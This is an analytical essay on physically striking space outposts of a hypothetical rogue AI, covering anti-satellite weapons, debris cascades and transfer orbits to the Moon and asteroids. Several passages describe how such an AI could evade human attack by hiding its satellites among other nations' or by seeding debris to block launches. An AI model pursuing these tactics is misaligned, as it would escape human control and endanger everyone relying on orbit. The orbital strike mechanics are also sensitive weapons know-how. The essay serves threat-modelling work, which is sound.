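American officials differ in how confident they are that China can send a weapon to GEO. In July 2026 the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) said that China "may already have a basic ASAT [anti-satellite] capability" against higher orbits, and cited an intelligence assessment that China probably intends to field weapons able to reach GEO. Ron Lerch, a Space Force intelligence adviser, went further and said China had already shown that it could send a direct-ascent weapon there (Werner, 2026, *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space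 systems*). In 2024 the Secure World Foundation judged that China's high-altitude capability was probably still experimental. That is the safer reading, since a weapon that reaches GEO must still hit its target.

### How a co-orbital weapon approaches

A weapon in orbit can wait near a target for months, and an ordinary satellite launcher can carry one to geostationary orbit. To stay beside another satellite, the weapon must orbit in the same plane.

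Every orbit lies in a flat plane through the centre of the Earth. Two satellites at the same height but in different planes can cross paths at several kilometres a second. Turning the plane of a circular orbit through an angle θ requires a delta-v of 2v × sin(θ/2), where v is the orbital speed. At 550 km, that is 0.13 km/s for one degree and 1.3 km/s for ten degrees. The ten-degree turn takes more than 40% of the delta-v needed to escape the Earth from that orbit.

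Matching the target's orbital plane takes the least fuel if the weapon launches when the Earth's rotation carries the launch site under the target's orbit. The Space Review reports that Russia appears to have timed the launch of Cosmos 2558 this way in August 2022, to match the plane of a classified American imaging satellite. A weapon already in orbit can wait for its plane to drift into line with the target's. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns orbital planes around the planet's axis, and lower orbits turn faster. For orbits tilted 53 degrees to the equator, a weapon at 450 km gains about a quarter of a degree a day on a target at 550 km, so making up 10 degrees takes about six weeks.

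Next, the weapon has to catch up with the target along the orbit, a step called phasing. It drops into a slightly lower orbit, where it goes round faster, and climbs back when it has caught up. For a small drop Δh, it gains this angle on each orbit:

540° × Δh / r

A weapon that drops 50 km from a 550 km orbit gains 3.9 degrees on its target each orbit. If the target starts on the opposite side of the Earth, the weapon needs 46 orbits, or about three days, to reach it. The two burns, to enter and leave the lower orbit, require a total speed change of only about 55 m/s. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a discussion at an American policy institute, the analyst Clayton Swope describes a foreign satellite in the same plane as one's own as the most worrying kind in low Earth orbit. Such a satellite needs little fuel to attack, and an ordinary communications or imaging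 satellite would have no reason to be there.

For the last few kilometres, the weapon can approach at a few metres a second or less, guided by its own cameras or radar. It can then do several things:

- Ram the target. An American payload collided with a rocket stage in a 220 km orbit in 1986, while the stage's engine was running.
- Explode nearby and spray it with fragments, as the Soviet Union's co-orbital weapons did.
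- Fire a projectile. The Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 released an object at 140 to 186 m/s in July 2020.
- Grab the target and move it. In 2022 China's SJ-21 hauled a dead navigation satellite out of GEO.
- Jam its radio or damage its electronics from close range.

The object from Cosmos 2543 moved at 186 m/s, about as fast as an air-rifle pellet. At that speed, a projectile carries about 1,600 times less energy per kilogram than a kill vehicle at 7.4 km/s. It might still ruin solar panels or puncture a radiator, but it probably wouldn't shatter a satellite.

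### Who has co-orbital weapons

Russia's programme is the best documented. The Space Force lists probable prototypes launched into LEO in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. In May 2026 Russia also used a lot of fuel to move four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses for intelligence.

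The Russian effort may now extend to GEO. Cosmos 2589 entered an elongated orbit in June 2025, released a smaller satellite, and practised close approaches with it, at times to less than 1 km. In November it began circularising its orbit. The Space Review predicted that it would reach GEO in April 2026 and give Russia its first co-orbital weapon there. Cosmos 2589 hasn't attacked anything, so the claim that it is a weapon depends on its resemblance to earlier Russian craft.

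No one else has publicly shown as much skill in GEO as China. Besides towing the navigation satellite, SJ-21 docked with another craft, SJ-25, in 2025 and apparently took on fuel, which nobody had done in GEO before. Refuelling would let a co-orbital weapon keep pursuing targets after it had used up its original fuel. One manoeuvre during these operations used about as much fuel as a satellite normally burns in six years, according to Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation at the CSIS event. Altman (2026) reports in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* that China also fired a weapon from a satellite in October 2026, at or near the time of a missile launch from the Earth.

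The United States announced in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit. The Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, called them "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the Joint Force", according to Randolph (2026) in *It's official*. Meink gave no details, so the weapons could be anything from jammers to projectiles. Altman reports that in December Meink again declined to say what kind of weapons the US had tested. The announcement is good evidence that the weapons exist, but it reveals almost nothing about which targets they could destroy.

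Countries may develop more weapons that could strike targets in orbit. According to *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026), the US has awarded contracts for prototypes of space-based missile interceptors, and France, Germany, India and Japan have shown interest in "bodyguard" satellites that could also attack.

A satellite that detects an approach can move away. When the American satellite USA 270 approached two Chinese satellites in GEO in January 2022, both moved away before it came closer than about 73 km. If the target keeps moving away, the success of a co-orbital attack depends on which spacecraft has more fuel, unless the weapon can strike from a distance.

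### Thousands of targets

States developed anti-satellite weapons for short lists of targets. The Soviet Union's conventional ones, for example, threatened a relatively small number of American early-warning satellites, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). A rogue AI that ran on a large constellation would be harder to disable, because the network could lose many satellites and keep working.

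Lerch argues that shooting down satellites costs too much if each multimillion-dollar missile removes only one satellite out of 1,000. This depends on the price of the satellite. If a missile costs C and destroys its target with probability p, destroying one satellite costs C/p on average. The table uses illustrative round figures, with a $10 million missile that succeeds 80% of the time.

| | Small communications satellite | Large data-centre satellite |
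|---|---|---|
| Cost of one satellite in orbit | $1 million | $20 million |
| Average cost of destroying it | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Attacker's cost for 1,000 satellites | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Owner's loss | $1 billion | $20 billion |

The attacker pays 12.5 times as much as the owner loses in the first case, but less than the owner loses in the second. A $30 million missile would triple the attacker's costs, making them higher than the owner's losses in both cases. But the ratio of costs to losses matters most in a long war, when the owner keeps replacing what the attacker destroys. Today all replacement satellites come from Earth, where governments could stop the launches. A government that believed a rogue AI threatened its survival would hardly be deterred by a cost of $12.5 billion.

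The supply of missiles is a tighter limit. The US has 44 ground-based interceptors and hundreds of SM-3s, though some of the SM-3s are older versions that can't climb above 600 km. The Secure World Foundation expects the number of ships able to fire SM-3s to rise to 69 by 2030, and suggests that they could spread out to hit a group of satellites almost at once. China and Russia don't publish their stocks. Militaries can also end up with fewer missiles than they planned. The US Air Force wanted 112 ASM-135s but got only 15 before the programme ended in 1988.

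If the US had 500 SM-3s, all able to reach their targets, and fired them along with every ground-based interceptor, it would destroy about 435 satellites at an 80% success rate. That would be far more than enough for any orbital data centre now flying, but only 4% of today's Starlink network and 0.04% of a million-satellite constellation. Firing them all would also leave the country without its main defence against long-range nuclear missiles.

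Building more missiles would help against a few thousand satellites, but not against the full Starmind network SpaceX plans. Under the FCC's schedule, Starmind would grow from a tenth of its final size in 2035 to half in 2038, adding about 365 satellites a day. An attacker would have to fire more than 450 missiles a day just to stop it from growing.

Co-orbital weapons might be more effective if each could attack several satellites. Many of the planned data centres would fly in dawn-dusk orbits, whose planes nearly coincide, so a weapon among them could move from one to the next without using much propellant to change its orbital plane. With 500 m/s of delta-v, it could move halfway round the orbit nine times in about a month, or make many more moves between close neighbours. At nine targets each, about 110 weapons could attack 1,000 satellites. But no country has publicly demonstrated a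 weapon that destroys one satellite after another, and the targets would have weeks to respond.

Lerch's alternative is a powerful microwave beam from the ground, which could fire repeatedly without using up missiles. The Space Review describes Russia's work on a more drastic option, a nuclear weapon in orbit, as a response to constellations like Starlink. One explosion could disable satellites across much of LEO, including Russia's own.

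## Debris as a reason not to strike

A missile that shatters one satellite leaves thousands of fragments, which endanger every other satellite at a similar height, including the attacker's own. A government might therefore hesitate to attack an outpost in Earth orbit. This concern hardly applies to an outpost on the Moon or an asteroid, because nearly all the wreckage would stay far from the orbits people use.

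### What a collision leaves behind

Whether a satellite shatters depends on the energy of the impact relative to the satellite's mass. In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, Lewis and Kessler use the rule that a projectile at 10 km/s breaks up a satellite completely if it has at least 1/1,250 of the satellite's mass, which is equivalent to 40 joules per gram of satellite. The American test in 1985 delivered about 460 joules per gram by hitting an 850 kg satellite with a 16 kg projectile at 7 km/s.

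Most of the fragments are small. In a laboratory test that Lewis and Kessler describe, a 570 g projectile hit a 56 kg model satellite and produced more than 200,000 pieces over 2 mm across. Operators can usually track pieces larger than about 10 cm and steer around them. Pieces of 1 cm are too small to track but can wreck a satellite. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) estimated that more than 1.2 million objects of at least 1 cm were in orbit, while surveillance networks tracked about 40,000.

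### How long fragments stay up

Thin air slows a fragment, and it sinks towards the Earth at a rate of:

r × ρ × C × v × A/m

Here r is the distance from the centre of the Earth, ρ is the density of the air, v is the orbital speed and C is a drag factor of about 2.2. A/m is the fragment's area divided by its mass, so light, flat pieces fall fastest. The table uses air densities for average solar activity and Lewis and Kessler's average of 102 kg of mass per square metre of area for fragments heavy enough to shatter a satellite.

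| Height | Initial rate of descent | Time to fall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1.8 km a day | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 550 km | 24 m a day | About 7 years |
| 800 km | 1.1 m a day | About 200 years |
| 36,000 km | Practically zero | Indefinite |

A collision also throws some pieces into higher orbits. A fragment that gains 100 m/s at an altitude of 300 km rises to about 650 km, but it returns to 300 km on every orbit and reenters the atmosphere within about a year.

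In real tests, debris has stayed in orbit longer when the satellite was destroyed at a higher altitude. All the catalogued fragments from the 1985 test, which Lewis and Kessler place at 525 km, fell within about 15 years. ESA (2026) attributes a spike in re-entering debris in 2022 to the satellite Russia destroyed at 480 km in November 2021. China's 2007 test, at 865 km, made 3,536 trackable pieces, which the Secure World Foundation expects to stay in orbit for decades.

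Weapon tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 were still in orbit in early 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). A year earlier, the foundation's *Counterspace is a Growth Industry* (2025) listed 2,920 of 6,851 pieces as still in orbit. Allowing for the 53 newly catalogued pieces, about 200 fell in a year, or 7% of those in orbit. Even that rate is probably faster than usual, because the Sun was very active in 2025 and solar activity swells the upper atmosphere.

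### How a cascade starts

Fragments can shatter other satellites, whose fragments then shatter more. This is Kessler syndrome, named after Donald Kessler, who described it in 1978. Fin Moorhouse gives a simple version of the balance in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025):

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

N is the number of objects in low orbit, L is the number launched each year, λ is the fraction that drag and deliberate disposal remove each year, and β sets how quickly collisions create new objects. The last term contains N² because doubling the number of objects doubles both the possible targets and the objects that could hit each one. Once N exceeds λ/β, collisions create objects faster than they disappear, even if launches stop.

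The result depends heavily on the removal rate. Moorhouse starts with 20,000 objects, adds 3,000 a year and sets β at one millionth. The total passes 200,000 within 35 years if 5% of objects disappear each year, but levels off at about 35,000 if 12% do. Moorhouse notes that the equation exaggerates later growth, since smaller fragments are less likely to hit each other and less able to break things.

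Lewis and Kessler calculate the tipping point from real break-ups, in which a shattered satellite typically leaves about 112 fragments heavy enough to shatter another of the same mass. If, on average, more than one of these fragments shatters another satellite before falling out of orbit, the number of break-ups grows. With their equation and the air densities used above, the tipping point is roughly 10,000 intact satellites and rocket stages between 550 and 1,020 km, but only about 500 between 800 and 1,020 km. They conclude that by March 2025 the population had reached or passed the tipping point at nearly all heights from 520 to 1,000 km. They assume that operators keep replacing lost satellites but do not manoeuvre to avoid collisions.

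A runaway cascade would still be slow. ESA ran 100 simulations of the next 200 years for each scenario and found that debris in LEO would probably increase even with no further launches, and that continuing current practice could lead to a cascade over the coming centuries. *The Economics of Orbit Use* (Rao and Rondina, 2022) also models the commercial incentives to launch and gives start dates for a cascade ranging from 2040 to 2184. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* finds that random variation in collisions can also set off a cascade when average conditions would not. But *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) says the early effects of a major collision would resemble an oil spill more than a sudden end to spaceflight.

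A government fighting a rogue AI would probably care more about the first few years, when fragments from its own strikes would cause most of the damage.

### What 10, 100 or 1,000 strikes would add

A rough estimate for satellites at about 550 km needs four assumptions:

- Each satellite weighs about 1 tonne and breaks into 1,500 trackable pieces. Real break-ups have produced from under 200 to more than 3,500.
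- The number of pieces larger than a given size varies as the size to the power −1.71, the standard value Lewis and Kessler use. This gives about 77,000 pieces over 1 cm for each satellite.
- The fragments spread evenly through a band 200 km thick and pass other satellites at an average of 7.5 km/s.
- Nothing has fallen yet, and no further collisions have occurred.

| Satellites destroyed | Trackable pieces | Pieces over 1 cm | Hits a year on a 10 m² satellite in the band |
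|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,000 | 770,000 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 7.7 million | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 million | 77 million | 1.5 |

Ten strikes would increase the number of tracked objects by more than a third, but any one satellite would still have good odds of surviving for years. After 1,000 strikes, an ordinary satellite in the band would probably take a damaging hit within months. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but a thousand strikes would still be far more dangerous to satellites than ten.

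By the same figures, satellites would fail long before a cascade developed. If 10,000 other satellites shared the band after 100 strikes, pieces over 1 cm would hit them about 1,500 times a year, but the heavy fragments would shatter only about four of them a year.

Most of the debris from strikes at 550 km would fall out of orbit within 15 years, but much of the debris from strikes at 850 km would stay up for generations. SpaceX's planned Starmind constellation would occupy both altitudes.

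### Striking without shattering

An attacker could reduce the debris by keeping the impact energy below 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. At 7.4 km/s, a projectile hitting a 1-tonne satellite would have to weigh less than about 1.5 kg, far less than existing kill vehicles. A 1 kg projectile moving as slowly as the one Russia's Cosmos 2543 released would deliver only 0.02 joules per gram to the same satellite and create few fragments.

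Jamming and lasers can avoid a collision. Samson and Brett report that countries at war are using only non-destructive weapons against space systems, and the Secure World Foundation notes that France and Germany are interested in lasers for this purpose. These methods are less certain to stop a rogue AI, which might repair a satellite or wait for the jamming to end.

A disabled satellite also remains a hazard because it can no longer avoid collisions. ESA attributes 96% of the long-term debris risk in LEO to inactive satellites and rocket stages. Disabling a thousand satellites would create much less debris at first than shattering them, but the dead satellites could contribute to a cascade of collisions later.

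Pushing a satellite into the atmosphere leaves the least debris. From 550 km, slowing it by about 130 m/s lowers the other side of its orbit to 100 km, where drag soon brings it down. A co-orbital weapon would have to grab the target first, so this would suit a few large satellites better than thousands of small ones. In GEO, where there is too little drag to bring satellites down, a weapon could tow the target out of the way, as China did with a dead navigation satellite.

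### Could debris trap people on Earth?

If debris blocked launches, an attack on an outpost in LEO could prevent later attacks on outposts farther away. Moorhouse tests this possibility with a simple model, in what the study calls a rough research note. The expected number of lethal hits during a launch is:

n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed at which fragments pass it, and T is the time it spends among them. Moorhouse assumes a cross-section of 100 square metres and a climb from 250 to 1,250 km in 500 seconds. Moorhouse uses the rate at which debris currently destroys satellites to estimate 10⁻¹¹ lethal hits per square metre per second. This gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ hits per launch, or one lost rocket in 2 million.

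For a severe natural cascade, Moorhouse assumes debris 500,000 times as dangerous as today's. A launch would then take 0.25 lethal hits on average, which gives it a 78% chance of getting through. People would need about 28% more launches to deliver the same cargo. Rockets would usually survive because they spend only 500 seconds among the fragments, while a satellite stays there for years. A kill vehicle with a cross-section of 1 square metre would have only about a 0.25% risk of a lethal hit in that time.

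Somebody could cause worse debris by deliberately releasing millions of tonnes of tiny projectiles, though much less might be enough. In Moorhouse's worst case, every grain is 1 mm across and every hit is fatal. At ten expected hits per launch, people would need about 15,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, and at 100 expected hits launching would be hopeless.

The study's estimates for these levels, about 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes of grains, contain two errors. Its formula actually gives 59,000 and 590,000 tonnes, because kilograms were converted incorrectly. The formula also includes only the 1,000 km that the rocket climbs, although fragments passing at 10 km/s cover 5,000 km in 500 seconds. Correcting both gives about 12,000 and 120,000 tonnes, or 80 and 800 flights of a rocket that carries 150 tonnes. Moorhouse expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times higher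 than the worst case, since many hits would not be fatal.

Shielding would make rockets harder to stop with debris. A Whipple shield is a thin outer sheet with a gap behind it. A fast grain shatters on the sheet, and the pieces spread out before they reach the main wall. With a 20 cm gap, a main wall less than 1 cm thick can stop a 1 cm piece of aluminium travelling at 10 km/s. Moorhouse estimates that a rocket the size of a Falcon 9 would need about 10 tonnes of this shielding, compared with 75 tonnes for a single solid wall. Grains designed to pass through the outer sheet intact might defeat the shield, and Moorhouse leaves that question open.

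Moorhouse concludes that launches would probably remain possible. The case is strong for debris from strikes on satellites, because the risk to rockets today is so low that most would survive even an enormous increase. It is weaker if a capable adversary deliberately disperses debris, because whether rockets survive then depends on untested shields.

### Would a government accept the price?

Debris would more likely make some orbits unusable for decades. In LEO, this would disrupt much of the world's satellite internet, weather monitoring and imaging. Moorhouse also lists missile warning among the main losses, but most early-warning satellites operate in or near GEO or on elongated orbits that reach similar heights, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. Navigation satellites, at around 20,000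 km, would also escape most of the damage. An attacker could still lose satellites it needed to track the remaining outposts, along with any co-orbital weapons waiting in LEO.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that no state has ever used a direct-ascent missile against another state's satellite. In 2022 the US pledged to stop destructive tests of such missiles, and the UN General Assembly backed a similar commitment, although China and Russia voted against it. But this restraint developed in peacetime and in wars where neither side expected to lose everything. A government convinced that a rogue AI threatened human survival would have little reason to leave the AI alone just to protect satellite internet.

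Convincing governments to strike would take time, and debris gives them a reason to wait. Debris from one country's strike could damage other countries' satellites, so those countries might demand proof of a threat or try other methods first. If the outpost grew from 10 satellites to 1,000 while they debated, destroying it would create about a hundred times as much debris. Debris is therefore also a reason to strike early, when evidence of a threat is weakest.

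### Debris as the AI's shield or weapon

A rogue AI could exploit this hesitation by placing its satellites among those of many countries, preferably at 800 km or higher, where debris would last longest. This would give them little protection once an attack began. A data-centre satellite with 1,000 square metres of panels and radiators has 100 times the area of the satellite in the table, so after ten strikes debris could hit it about 1.5 times a year on average. Some hits would only puncture solar panels, but one that punctured a cooling loop could shut down the computers.

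An AI established on the Moon would have less to lose from filling LEO with debris, and could do so to hold back human launches while its outpost grew. Moorhouse considers this case and notes that escaping the Moon takes about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with about 32 to reach LEO from the ground. But rock thrown towards the Earth would swing past it and return to the Moon's distance on an orbit of about ten days. It would have to lose speed to settle into LEO, perhaps over 10 to 20 passes through the upper atmosphere, which would take three to six months. Loose sand can't steer through those passes, and most of it would burn up or stay on elongated orbits.

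The AI would therefore need thousands of tonnes of grains and a fleet of steerable craft to deliver them, and it would have to replace the grains as they fell. A 1 mm grain of rock sinks about 75 times faster than the heavy fragments in the earlier table, so it would last about two weeks at 500 km and three years at 800 km. An AI with enough lunar industry to maintain such a barrier could seriously obstruct launches from Earth, but people would have had the whole time it was building that industry to attack it.

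## Flight paths and travel times to the Moon and asteroids

A weapon sent to the Moon or an asteroid can crash at full speed, so it needs much less delta-v than a craft that has to stop there. Leaving a 550 km Earth orbit for the Moon takes about 3.1 km/s of delta-v. Landing takes roughly another 2.8 km/s, because the Moon has no air to slow the craft. With an exhaust speed of 3.1 km/s, a craft that weighs 10 tonnes on its way to the Moon could hit it with almost all of that mass, but could land only about 4 tonnes.

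### The Moon

The cheapest simple path to the Moon is half of a long ellipse, with its lowest point on the starting orbit and its highest point at the Moon's distance. Engineers call this a Hohmann transfer. The speed at any point on an ellipse is:

v = √(μ × (2/r − 1/a))

Here a is half the length of the ellipse (195,700 km), and r and μ mean the same as before. At the start, v is 10.63 km/s. The craft already orbits at 7.59 km/s, so the engine must add 3.05 km/s. The flight takes π√(a³/μ), or five days.

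Increasing the craft's boost from 3.07 km/s to 3.14 km/s, enough to escape the Earth altogether, cuts the trip to the Moon from three days to 2.1. Some slower routes use the Sun's gravity to reduce the braking needed on arrival. NASA's two GRAIL probes took such a route in 2011, and the trip lasted about three and a half months. These routes don't help with a strike, because the striking craft doesn't brake.

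People could launch weapons at the Moon from the ground on almost any day, because the Earth's rotation carries the launch site into line with the right path. A weapon already in orbit has to wait until the Moon is about to cross the plane of that orbit. For an orbit 550 km up and tilted 53 degrees to the equator, the plane turns 4.5 degrees a day and the Moon moves 13.2 degrees a day in the opposite direction, so they line up about every ten days. Keeping weapons in several orbital planes would shorten the wait.

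The Moon's gravity speeds up a weapon as it approaches. The impact speed is √(v∞² + vₑ²), where v∞ is the weapon's speed relative to the Moon before this acceleration and vₑ is the Moon's escape speed, 2.4 km/s. On the five-day path, v∞ is 0.83 km/s and the weapon hits at 2.5 km/s. On the 2.1-day path, it hits at 2.9 km/s.

### Reaching the far side

A weapon launched from Earth can directly hit much of the Moon's far side. On the five-day path, the weapon is moving slowly when it reaches the Moon's orbit, and the Moon catches up with it from behind. The weapon therefore arrives over the Moon's leading face, half of which is on the near side and half on the far side. The Moon's gravity bends the path further around the Moon. By the standard equations for such a path, the weapon can strike the middle of the far side at about 32 degrees above the horizontal.

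The 2.1-day path can't reach that point, because the weapon approaches mostly from the direction of the Earth and moves too fast for the Moon to bend its path enough. Two other routes cover the rest of the far side:

- **Falling back from beyond the Moon.** The weapon climbs to about 513,000 km from the Earth and hits the Moon on its way down. This takes 3.07 km/s and about 12 days, and the weapon can come down steeply on most of the far side.
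- **Entering lunar orbit first.** Braking into a low orbit takes about 0.8 km/s. From a polar orbit the weapon can reach any site within two weeks, but it hits at only about 1.7 km/s and at a shallow angle unless it burns more propellant.

NASA's Ranger 4 hit the far side of the Moon by accident in April 1962, 64 hours after launch, because its onboard computer had failed. Hitting a chosen building there would be much harder. The Moon would block radio contact with the Earth just before impact, so the weapon would need a relay satellite or would have to steer itself.

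### Near-Earth asteroids

Getting to an asteroid means leaving the Earth with some speed to spare. If v∞ is now the speed left over after escaping the Earth, the craft must leave its 550 km orbit at:

v = √(10.73² + v∞²)

The square of a craft's departure speed equals the square of escape speed plus the square of the speed it has left after escaping Earth. A small increase in departure speed above escape speed therefore leaves the craft with much more speed afterward. A craft that needs 2.8 km/s left over must leave at 11.1 km/s, only 0.37 km/s above escape speed.

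Most published delta-v figures for asteroids include the burn to stop there. *Ultra-Low Delta-v Objects and the Human Exploration of Asteroids* (Elvis, McDowell and colleagues, 2011) covers a list of 6,699 near-Earth objects. The lowest delta-v from LEO to an orbit matching the object's was 3.8 km/s, and the most common was around 6.65 km/s. Only 65 objects, about 1%, needed less than 4.5 km/s, and nearly all of those were under 140 metres across. The list dates from 2010, and astronomers have found many more small asteroids since.

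A strike usually needs much less. If an asteroid crosses the Earth's orbit, the weapon can leave the Earth at just over escape speed and meet the asteroid at the crossing point. The asteroid's own motion then supplies most of the impact speed.

The best-studied recent case is 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that briefly seemed to have a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) have since ruled out that impact in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, but the mission plans are still useful. Hibberd and Eubanks (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*, found good launch dates for a flyby from late 2027 through most of 2028, and again from late 2031 through most of 2032. Most of the best flights would take less than a year. The least demanding would need barely more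 than escape speed, which takes a boost of about 3.1 km/s from a 550 km orbit.

The lowest-energy flights arrive in December, when a weapon that steers by camera would see mostly the asteroid's dark side. Arriving in September or October puts the Sun behind the camera. A September arrival requires about 3.5 km/s from the same orbit, based on the launch energy given by Hibberd and Eubanks.

### Why good launch windows can be years apart

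Asteroid 2024 YR4 takes about four years to go round the Sun and spends most of that time well outside the Earth's orbit. Flights that need little energy meet it when it comes back towards the Earth's orbit, so launch windows repeat about every four years. Launches between windows are possible, but they usually need more energy or a longer flight. The Watchers, a site that reports on natural hazards, described one plan to launch in April 2030 and hit the asteroid in August 2032, after 28 months.

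Asteroids on orbits like the Earth's have a different problem. They move at nearly the same speed as the Earth, so they take a long time to catch up with it or fall behind. If an asteroid takes T years to orbit the Sun, the time between close approaches in years is:

S = 1 / |1 − 1/T|

The easiest object to reach on Elvis and colleagues' list, 2006 RH120, has an orbital period (T) of 1.05 years, so it returns near Earth about every 21 years (S). They found that most of the easiest targets return only every 20 years or more.

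Launch windows can also come in clusters. *Physical and dynamical characterisation of low Delta-V NEA (190491) 2000 FJ10* (2012) examined an asteroid that completes two orbits in almost exactly three years. Launch windows come about three years apart, but the ones that let a craft match the asteroid's velocity with a velocity change of less than 1 km/s after leaving the Earth occur from 2000 to 2012 and then not again until 2047 to 2059.

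The AI could choose from thousands of asteroids and settle one that is easy to reach when it leaves, while an attacker would be limited to the launch windows that asteroid offers afterwards. *Mission Opportunities for Human Exploration of Nearby Planetary Bodies* (2016) found 107 opportunities for year-long round trips to near-Earth objects between 2015 and 2025. An AI that didn't need to come back would have more. If it wanted to ship material home, it would have another reason to choose an asteroid with an Earth-like orbit. *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2013) notes that the return trip matters more to a miner than the outbound trip because the ore weighs far more than the equipment.

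A weapon that is ready to go can always reach an asteroid on an Earth-like orbit within about 18 months, so an attacker doesn't have to wait 20 years for the asteroid to come back. Suppose the asteroid is on the opposite side of the Sun from the Earth, on a circular orbit the same size as the Earth's. The weapon can enter an 18-month orbit and return to its starting point just as the asteroid gets there. This requires a v∞ of 3.3 km/s, or 3.65 km/s of delta-v from a 550 km orbit, and the weapon hits at 3.3 km/s. Reaching an asteroid elsewhere on the same circle takes less delta-v, less time or both. An asteroid on a tilted or elongated orbit would take more delta-v to reach.

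Launch opportunities are less regular in planetary-defence exercises. For an imaginary asteroid, NASA listed six example launches for a flyby between August 2024 and August 2034, spaced 15 months to just over three years apart, with flights of 10 to 20 months. NASA noted that other arrival dates were available, but relative costs ranged from one dollar sign to three. NASA's *PDC23 SMPAG Briefing*, for another exercise, warned planners that launch times "cannot move" because orbital dynamics fix them.

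Past missions fit these calculations. NASA's DART, which crashed into the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022, took ten months. Missions that had to stop at their asteroids took longer. OSIRIS-REx reached Bennu in 27 months, and Japan's Hayabusa2 reached Ryugu in 42. NEAR took four years to enter orbit around Eros, partly because an engine burn failed during its first attempt.

### The main asteroid belt

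For an asteroid in the middle of the belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, the cheapest path is again half an ellipse, this time around the Sun. Its half-length is (1 + 2.7)/2, or 1.85 astronomical units. The calculation has four steps:

1. The formula for speed on an ellipse, with the Sun's μ, gives 36.0 km/s at the start. The Earth already moves at 29.8 km/s, so v∞ is 6.2 km/s.
2. The craft must leave its 550 km orbit at √(10.73² + 6.2²), or 12.4 km/s. It already has 7.6 km/s, which leaves 4.8 km/s for the engine.
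3. A full orbit of this ellipse takes 1.85^1.5, or 2.52 years, so half takes 15 months.
4. The craft slows as it climbs away from the Sun and arrives at 13.3 km/s. The asteroid moves at 18.1 km/s in the same direction, so it hits the weapon at 4.8 km/s.

Stopping at the asteroid would take another 4.8 km/s. At an exhaust speed of 3.1 km/s, the AI would therefore need about 22 tonnes in low Earth orbit for every tonne it placed in the belt, while an attacker could hit the asteroid without stopping and would need 4.7 tonnes for every tonne that hit.

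The asteroid takes 4.4 years to orbit the Sun and moves 102 degrees during the 15-month flight, so it must be 78 degrees ahead of the Earth at launch. This alignment recurs every 15 to 16 months. An attacker who had just missed a launch window could therefore take about two and a half years to reach the asteroid, including the wait.

At the inner edge of the belt, the same calculation gives an impact speed of 4.2 km/s and a travel time of 12 months. At the outer edge, it gives 5.3 km/s and 19 months. Many belt asteroids have tilted orbits, so the weapon has to meet them where they cross the plane of the Earth's orbit or use propellant to leave that plane. The tilt also increases the impact speed, from 4.8 to 5.5 km/s for a 10-degree tilt at 2.7 astronomical units.

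### What a faster flight costs

A weapon can cut the trip to seven and a half months by leaving on a bigger ellipse, with a half-length of 3 astronomical units, and hitting the asteroid on the way out. This raises the starting speed around the Sun to 38.5 km/s, v∞ to 8.7 km/s and the delta-v to 6.2 km/s.

By the rocket equation, halving the flight time multiplies the starting mass by e^(1.4/3.1), or about 1.6, for the same final mass. But the final mass includes the empty tanks and engine, which get heavier as the amount of propellant increases. The table assumes a single-stage spacecraft of 100 tonnes in LEO, with tanks and engine that weigh a tenth as much as the propellant.

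| | 15-month path | 7.5-month path |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-v | 4.8 km/s | 6.2 km/s |
| Propellant | 79 tonnes | 86 tonnes |
| Tanks and engine | 8 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| Weapon | 13 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Speed at impact | 4.8 km/s | 13.2 km/s |

The faster weapon weighs less than half as much but carries more total energy, because energy rises with the square of the speed. Dropping tanks as they empty would narrow the gap in mass. Elvis and colleagues found that empty stages also make a large difference on real missions. Choosing an easy asteroid over a typical one doubled the payload when the empty upper stage had the proportions of Apollo 17's, and multiplied it by 4.4 when the stage had those of the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's.

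Flying faster shortens the trip but does not change how often the ideal alignment for each path recurs, which is every 15 to 16 months. A weapon with spare delta-v can, however, launch further from the ideal date.

### What today's rockets can send

Falcon Heavy is the most capable rocket that an attacker could buy in late 2026. SpaceX advertises that it can carry 26.7 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit or 16.8 tonnes towards Mars, if SpaceX doesn't recover any part of the rocket. The energy needed to reach the Moon falls between the two, so Falcon Heavy could probably send about 20 tonnes there. The well-lit flight to 2024 YR4 needs about as much energy as a flight to Mars, which suggests a payload of around 17 tonnes.

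In October 2024 Falcon Heavy launched NASA's Europa Clipper, a 6-tonne probe bound for Jupiter, with slightly more energy than the 15-month path to the main asteroid belt requires. On the 7.5-month path, the rocket could carry roughly 3 tonnes if its upper stage weighs 4 to 5 tonnes when empty.

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) can send more than 27 tonnes to the Moon, but it flies too rarely to deliver many weapons. Starship is designed to carry about 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit, so one launch could carry the 100-tonne spacecraft in the table. SpaceX hasn't yet flown a payload that heavy.

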